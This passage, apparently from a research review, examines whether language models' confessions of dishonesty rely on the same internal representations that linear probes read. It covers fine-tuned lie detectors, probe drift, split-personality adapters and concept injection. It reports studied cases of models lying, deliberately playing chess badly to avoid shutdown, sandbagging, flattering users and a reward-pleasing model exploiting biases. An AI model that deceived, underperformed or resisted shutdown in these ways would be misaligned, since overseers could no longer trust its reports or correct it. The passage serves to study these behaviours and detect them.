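This result does not establish that the confession found a disposition the probe missed. The adapter's claims are too unreliable to show that, and a model can underperform without representing itself as doing so. There is also no record of how the probe and the adapter scored the same replies.

### When training teaches a model to recognise the test

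The most direct way to get a model to admit its lies is to train it on labelled examples of them. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this with Google's Gemma 3 models in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August. They collected lies that open models told in 12 settings, including denying abilities, agreeing with mistaken users and playing chess badly to avoid being shut down. They then trained the Gemma models to answer yes or no when asked whether they had lied.

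The average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model without the training. More varied training data didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

In one exception, training on cases where the model denied it could make pictures out of text characters helped it detect deliberately bad chess. In another, training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity predicted success better than their categories of lie did. They suggest that some models have no access to the cause of their answers, that some apparent lies are closer to reflexes, and that a role may change what the model believes.

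The labels were also uncertain. When GPT-5 rechecked them, it changed about a quarter overall, and 46 percent in cases where a model defended its own earlier mistakes.

The study included no probes, but it is relevant to any comparison with them. Probes trained on one kind of lie also often fail on another. If a probe and a trained confession both respond to the form of a test, they will agree on that test and even make the same errors, without either using the model's information about itself. The honesty training by Wang and colleagues is less likely to have this problem because it used none of the five test settings.

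Models in these studies also judged transcripts better than they confessed. Every model Hopkins and colleagues tested detected lies better when the question was about another AI. Both untrained Qwen models did better as judges, and Wang and colleagues got better results by quoting the transcript than by asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when the question is about itself.

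A model can judge a transcript by reading it, as an outsider would, without any access to why it wrote the reply. It may accurately confess to a single lie in the same way. It can't do this when a user asks about a disposition at the start of a conversation, because there is no earlier reply to read.

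## Whether the confession depends on what the probe read

A model can produce a confession by rereading the transcript, so the confession can agree with a probe without depending on the information the probe read. Researchers can test for this dependence by tracking that information through honesty training, by keeping the original activations intact while the model confesses, or by altering those activations and checking whether the confession changes.

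### Following a direction through fine-tuning

A frozen probe is useful only if fine-tuning leaves the representation roughly where it was. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, before any chat training. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1.

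Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model. In the successors, this direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC, originally between 0.878 and 0.931, changed by no more than 0.027 on kinds of request they weren't trained on.

The geometry explains part of this. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and rotation by an angle θ is the only thing wrong with the frozen probe. The distance between the curves then shrinks by a factor of cos θ, so

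AUROC (frozen) = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUROC (refitted)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a refitted probe scores 0.92, a frozen one that is 30 degrees off should still score about 0.89. In the reasoning models, the frozen probes did better than the angles predicted, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the reasoning models, these directions had turned about as far as the safety direction. So if a flattery direction turns by 30 degrees during honesty training, that isn't by itself evidence that the training changed anything specific to flattery.

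These probes detect a property of the prompt, which is the same text for every model. A probe for a disposition, which is a property of the model itself, might not transfer as well. Anthropic's results on sleeper agents are more encouraging, because probe directions transferred well between agents with different hidden goals, as long as the agents shared a base model.

The type of honesty training may matter too. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely moved from those of the base models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The similarity for the reasoning models was 0.79 to 0.96. OpenAI's confession training, which rewards reports, might therefore disturb an early reading less than fine-tuning on written admissions would. However, the reinforcement learning in the models Tsatsos checked did not involve confessions.

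If a frozen probe fails, honesty training isn't necessarily the cause. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe whose F1 score was between 0.77 and 0.83 with a model's original prompt, and between 0.16 and 0.73 after researchers tuned the prompt. But padding of the same length lowered the score by a similar amount. A researcher who adds a long instruction to confess should therefore also test the probe with an equally long instruction about something else.

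Frozen sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. If a frozen autoencoder's output changes, the model's representation must have changed, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reasons, but the autoencoder may also have become a worse description of the activations. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on base models worked almost perfectly on the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly on that of a small Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that features usually stayed relevant after chat training but activated in different patterns. If a "flattery" feature becomes inactive after honesty training, the researcher should first check how well the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations.

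### What fine-tuning adds

A refitted probe has the opposite weakness, because it can pick up features that fine-tuning introduced. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Before fine-tuning, the best scores were between 0.725 and 0.838.

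The probe's success does not by itself show that the training created a representation of dishonesty. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two control copies on random data that did not differ in honesty, and a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too, from the first layer onwards. The direction separating the controls had little in common with the honesty direction, so the general effects of fine-tuning don't fully explain the result. But the honesty direction held up poorly on reworded versions of the questions, where it scored between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing.

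A probe may be able to distinguish almost any two fine-tuned copies of a model, so distinguishing a confessing model from its starting model would be very weak evidence of new self-knowledge.

Fine-tuning can even leave a readable trace of its subject on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through 33 model organisms and through the models they came from. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

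δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They then added a multiple of δ to a model's activations as it wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". An automated investigator with access to such results identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms, using five prompts to the models. Without those results, it identified the subject for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

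This complicates the comparison both before and after honesty training. Before it, a probe fitted to models narrowly trained to flatter may detect a trace of their training data that is present whatever the text is about, which is hard to call a belief about oneself. Honesty training is often narrow too, so a few hundred written admissions might leave their own trace. If that trace were the same on every prompt, it wouldn't change how a frozen probe ranks one model's replies, but it could change how the probe ranks different models, since the trace may be stronger in some than in others.

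Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training removed most of the trace that narrow training leaves. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training, but the models also learned the intended false facts less well. Mixing ordinary conversations into honesty training would still be worthwhile if the researcher plans to read the model's activations afterwards.

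### A frozen probe can change its meaning during a conversation

Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that what a probe tracks can shift even when the weights stay the same. Tran fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a factual question was right, froze the probe, and followed its score after the user replied.

When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, 81 of its wrong answers stayed wrong. On these, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.38 on average. The estimate also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. So the probe seemed to track whichever answer the model kept, whether or not it was correct.

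In Tran's results, when the probe scored questions it had not been fitted on, the rise on persistent errors was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and smaller for Llama-3-8B. The pattern did not hold for four other models.

If the flattering model denies flattery twice and the probe's score changes, the score may partly reflect that the model is sticking to its answer. As a precaution, the researcher should take her main reading before the model has answered, although the signal may be weaker then.

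### Keeping the original activations intact

*Split Personality Training* uses an adapter that stays off while the model answers a request, which might avoid many of these problems. The researchers then turn the adapter on and insert a marker and a short text, such as a statement in the model's own voice that it should now review its answer honestly. The model, now acting as an honest persona, writes a review that ends with "pass" or "fail". Nothing the persona learns can affect the original answers, because the adapter is off when the model writes them.

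The protection doesn't automatically cover the activations that the persona reads. In the simpler version, the model processes the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changes the activations slightly. The masked version keeps the adapter off for everything before the marker, like the switch in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, so the persona reads the original activations. Only the masked version avoids the objection that honesty training altered the representation of the conversation.

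The researchers tested both versions on the public copy of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model. Half the replies exploited one of the invented biases, and half were clean. For comparison, an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B read the same replies as an outsider. The table gives percentages.

| Reviewer | Biased replies detected | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-pleasing model, no adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
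| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Unmasked adapter, trained on ordinary Llama's replies | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Unmasked adapter, trained on the reward-pleasing model's replies | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Masked adapter, trained on ordinary Llama's replies | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |
| Masked adapter, trained on the reward-pleasing model's replies | 96.6 | 78.0 | 87.3 |

The headline 96 percent result comes from the version that recomputes the activations. The masked adapters still beat the outside reader by 12.6 and 15.1 points, but some of that lead may come from answering "fail" more readily. They answered "fail" on 8.5 and 22 percent of clean replies, while ordinary Llama almost never did.

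If the reviewers' scores followed two bell curves of equal width, we could allow for this by estimating the AUROC from the two rates:

AUROC = Φ((Φ⁻¹(share detected) + Φ⁻¹(share passed)) / √2)

This gives 0.92 for ordinary Llama, 0.94 and 0.97 for the masked adapters, and 0.99 for the unmasked ones. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that one masked adapter was barely better than ordinary Llama at telling the replies apart, and that much of the method's success depended on recomputing the activations.

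The rewiring account would predict this, although the researchers explain it differently. An unmasked adapter can learn to amplify signs of misconduct while the model rereads the conversation, so that the persona can pick them up later. The masked adapter has to find the same signs without that amplification. On this view, the information was already there but hard to reach.

The written reviews are better evidence than the scores are that the persona drew on the model. They often named the particular bias, and sometimes an invented Oxford study from the model's training documents. The adapter's training data contained none of these biases, so they must have come from the model. But as with the introspection adapter, the model may only have recalled them from its training documents.

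Masking also has no effect on a confession made without an earlier conversation. When the researchers turned on the persona in an empty conversation and asked about hidden objectives, it often listed biases, such as asking for tips when it writes in German. There was no earlier reply, so the model computed everything relevant with the adapter on. The same is true when a user asks a model whether it tends to flatter people.

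The researchers also compared an honest persona with linear probes on Qwen3-14B. On kinds of misconduct absent from training, the persona was right 90.6 percent of the time and the probe 81.0 percent. They did not report how often the two were right about the same replies.

The persona was bad at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. The researchers suggest that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, which leaves the persona nothing to detect. If they are right, this failure is mild evidence that the persona's successes depended on something the model represented.

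### A model's own transcripts and another model's

When a model rereads its own reply after the same prompt, it computes the same activations as when it wrote the reply, while another model computes different ones. A confession that uses the original activations should therefore be more accurate than another model's verdict on the same transcript. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

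A fair test needs two models and transcripts from both. Suppose model A judges 85 percent of its own replies correctly, and model B judges 75 percent of A's replies correctly. A's 10-point lead may just mean that it is the better judge. On B's replies, A scores 80 percent and B scores 78, so A leads by 2. The other 8 points of A's lead on its own replies can't come from A being the better judge overall, or from one set of replies being easier.

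They could come from familiarity, since a model may read its own writing style more easily. Transcripts in which two models give the same denial in the same words, like those Hollinsworth and colleagues collected, would rule this out.

Binder and colleagues popularised this kind of comparison in 2024. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model made better predictions than the second, but only on simple tasks. In Plunkett and colleagues' 2025 experiment with five preference weights, models could describe their own weights with some accuracy. To establish privileged access, the models would also have to describe those weights better than a second model that had seen the same choices.

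*Split Personality Training* includes a similar test. The researchers trained one persona for Gemma 3 12B on Gemma's own replies and another on replies from Qwen3-14B, then swapped the instructions in the test conversations so that they no longer matched the replies. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for the persona trained on Gemma's replies and by 4.5 points for the one trained on Qwen's. The Qwen-trained persona had never seen reviews of Gemma's own reasoning, so the researchers attribute its loss to surface cues and the Gemma-trained persona's additional 4.7-point loss to self-knowledge.

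That is a small effect, and the subtraction assumes both personas used surface cues to the same extent. A persona trained on Gemma's replies could also have learned more about how Gemma's wording relates to its instructions. The researchers call the estimate approximate.

Hopkins and colleagues found that models detect lies better when asked about another AI, which is some evidence against privileged access. But models may just be reluctant to accuse themselves, so a direct intervention would be more informative.

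### Changing the representation

An accurate report and an accurate probe can depend on different directions in the same model. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two probes on Qwen2.5-7B, one to predict how often the model gets a question right over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it states. Both probes worked, but the cosine similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were nearly at right angles.

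Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence. Orthogonal probe directions don't prove this, since two probes with very different weights can give similar scores. But the model's stated confidence was also badly calibrated, which fits their conclusion.

Adding a direction for stated confidence to the activations moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 45 percent down to 18 or up to 86, depending on the sign. Directions taken from base models also worked on the corresponding chat models, though not evenly. The Llama chat model's stated confidence started at 88 percent, and the same range of strengths moved it between 11 and 96.

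These results show that a researcher can control a self-report through a direction found before further training. But Miao and Ungar built that direction from the model's statements of confidence, so its effect on those statements is not very surprising. The corresponding test for a confession has to use the direction that the early probe read.

In the flattery example, the researcher would take the weights w of the original probe and remove that direction from the trained model's activations:

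h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

She would then ask the model about flattery again. If it now denies it, and removing random directions doesn't have the same effect, the confession depends on something the early probe read. If the model still confesses, the confession may come from elsewhere, or the information may have moved.

A rotation that hardly affects a frozen probe's AUROC can still spoil an attempt to remove what the probe reads. If honesty training has rotated the relevant direction by 30 degrees, removing the old direction leaves a component half as long as the original (sin 30°). A later layer that reads along the new direction still receives a quarter of the signal (sin² 30°), which might be enough for a confession. She should therefore repeat the test with a refitted direction.

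The intervention can also be so strong that the model can no longer write a sentence. If a confession disappears for that reason, its disappearance isn't evidence that it depended on what the probe read. When Zolfaghari added the honesty direction in multiples of the activations' average size, the rate of wrong answers rose and fell without a clear pattern, and many of the replies Zolfaghari inspected had broken down into repeated words.

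If a researcher adds the flattery direction to an ordinary model and the model says "I flatter people", the direction may simply have put the word "flatter" into the answer.

Concept injection can test for this. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added directions for known concepts to a model's activations, told the model that someone might have injected a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials Lindsey injected nothing. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified its subject as capital letters.

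Before it had written anything about capital letters, Claude said that it noticed something, so it can't have worked this out from its own text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a success rate of about 20 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false reports in trials without an injection. Lindsey doesn't claim that every detail is reliable, and suggests that Claude may have embellished when it described the thought as unnaturally intense.

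A competing explanation for the detections is that the model is reacting to odd-looking text and not to its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether a model notices an anomaly only because the injection makes the text in front of it look unlikely.

The researcher could adapt this design to confessions by adding the early flattery direction while the model reads the question and stopping before it answers. She would ask some models whether they flatter people and others whether whoever wrote a given transcript does. If both questions produce more admissions, the direction has probably made the topic more prominent or made "yes" more likely. If only the question about the model itself does, the direction seems to affect how the model describes itself. She should also check whether the model has started flattering people, because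 it might then be reporting a change that she caused.

A positive result would be strong evidence that the probe read something relevant to the confession, but it would not show whether honesty training taught the model to confess or drew out an ability it already had. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a small adapter taught models to detect injected directions with up to 95.5 percent accuracy and to name 71.2 percent of concepts absent from the training. So training can make a report depend on an internal state even if the model rarely reported that state before.

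The researcher can get closer to an answer by running the same intervention on the starting model, which still denies flattering people. Its words may not change, but she can measure the probability it assigns to an admission. If adding the early direction raises that probability and removing the direction lowers it, the information was already connected to the model's self-report before honesty training began.
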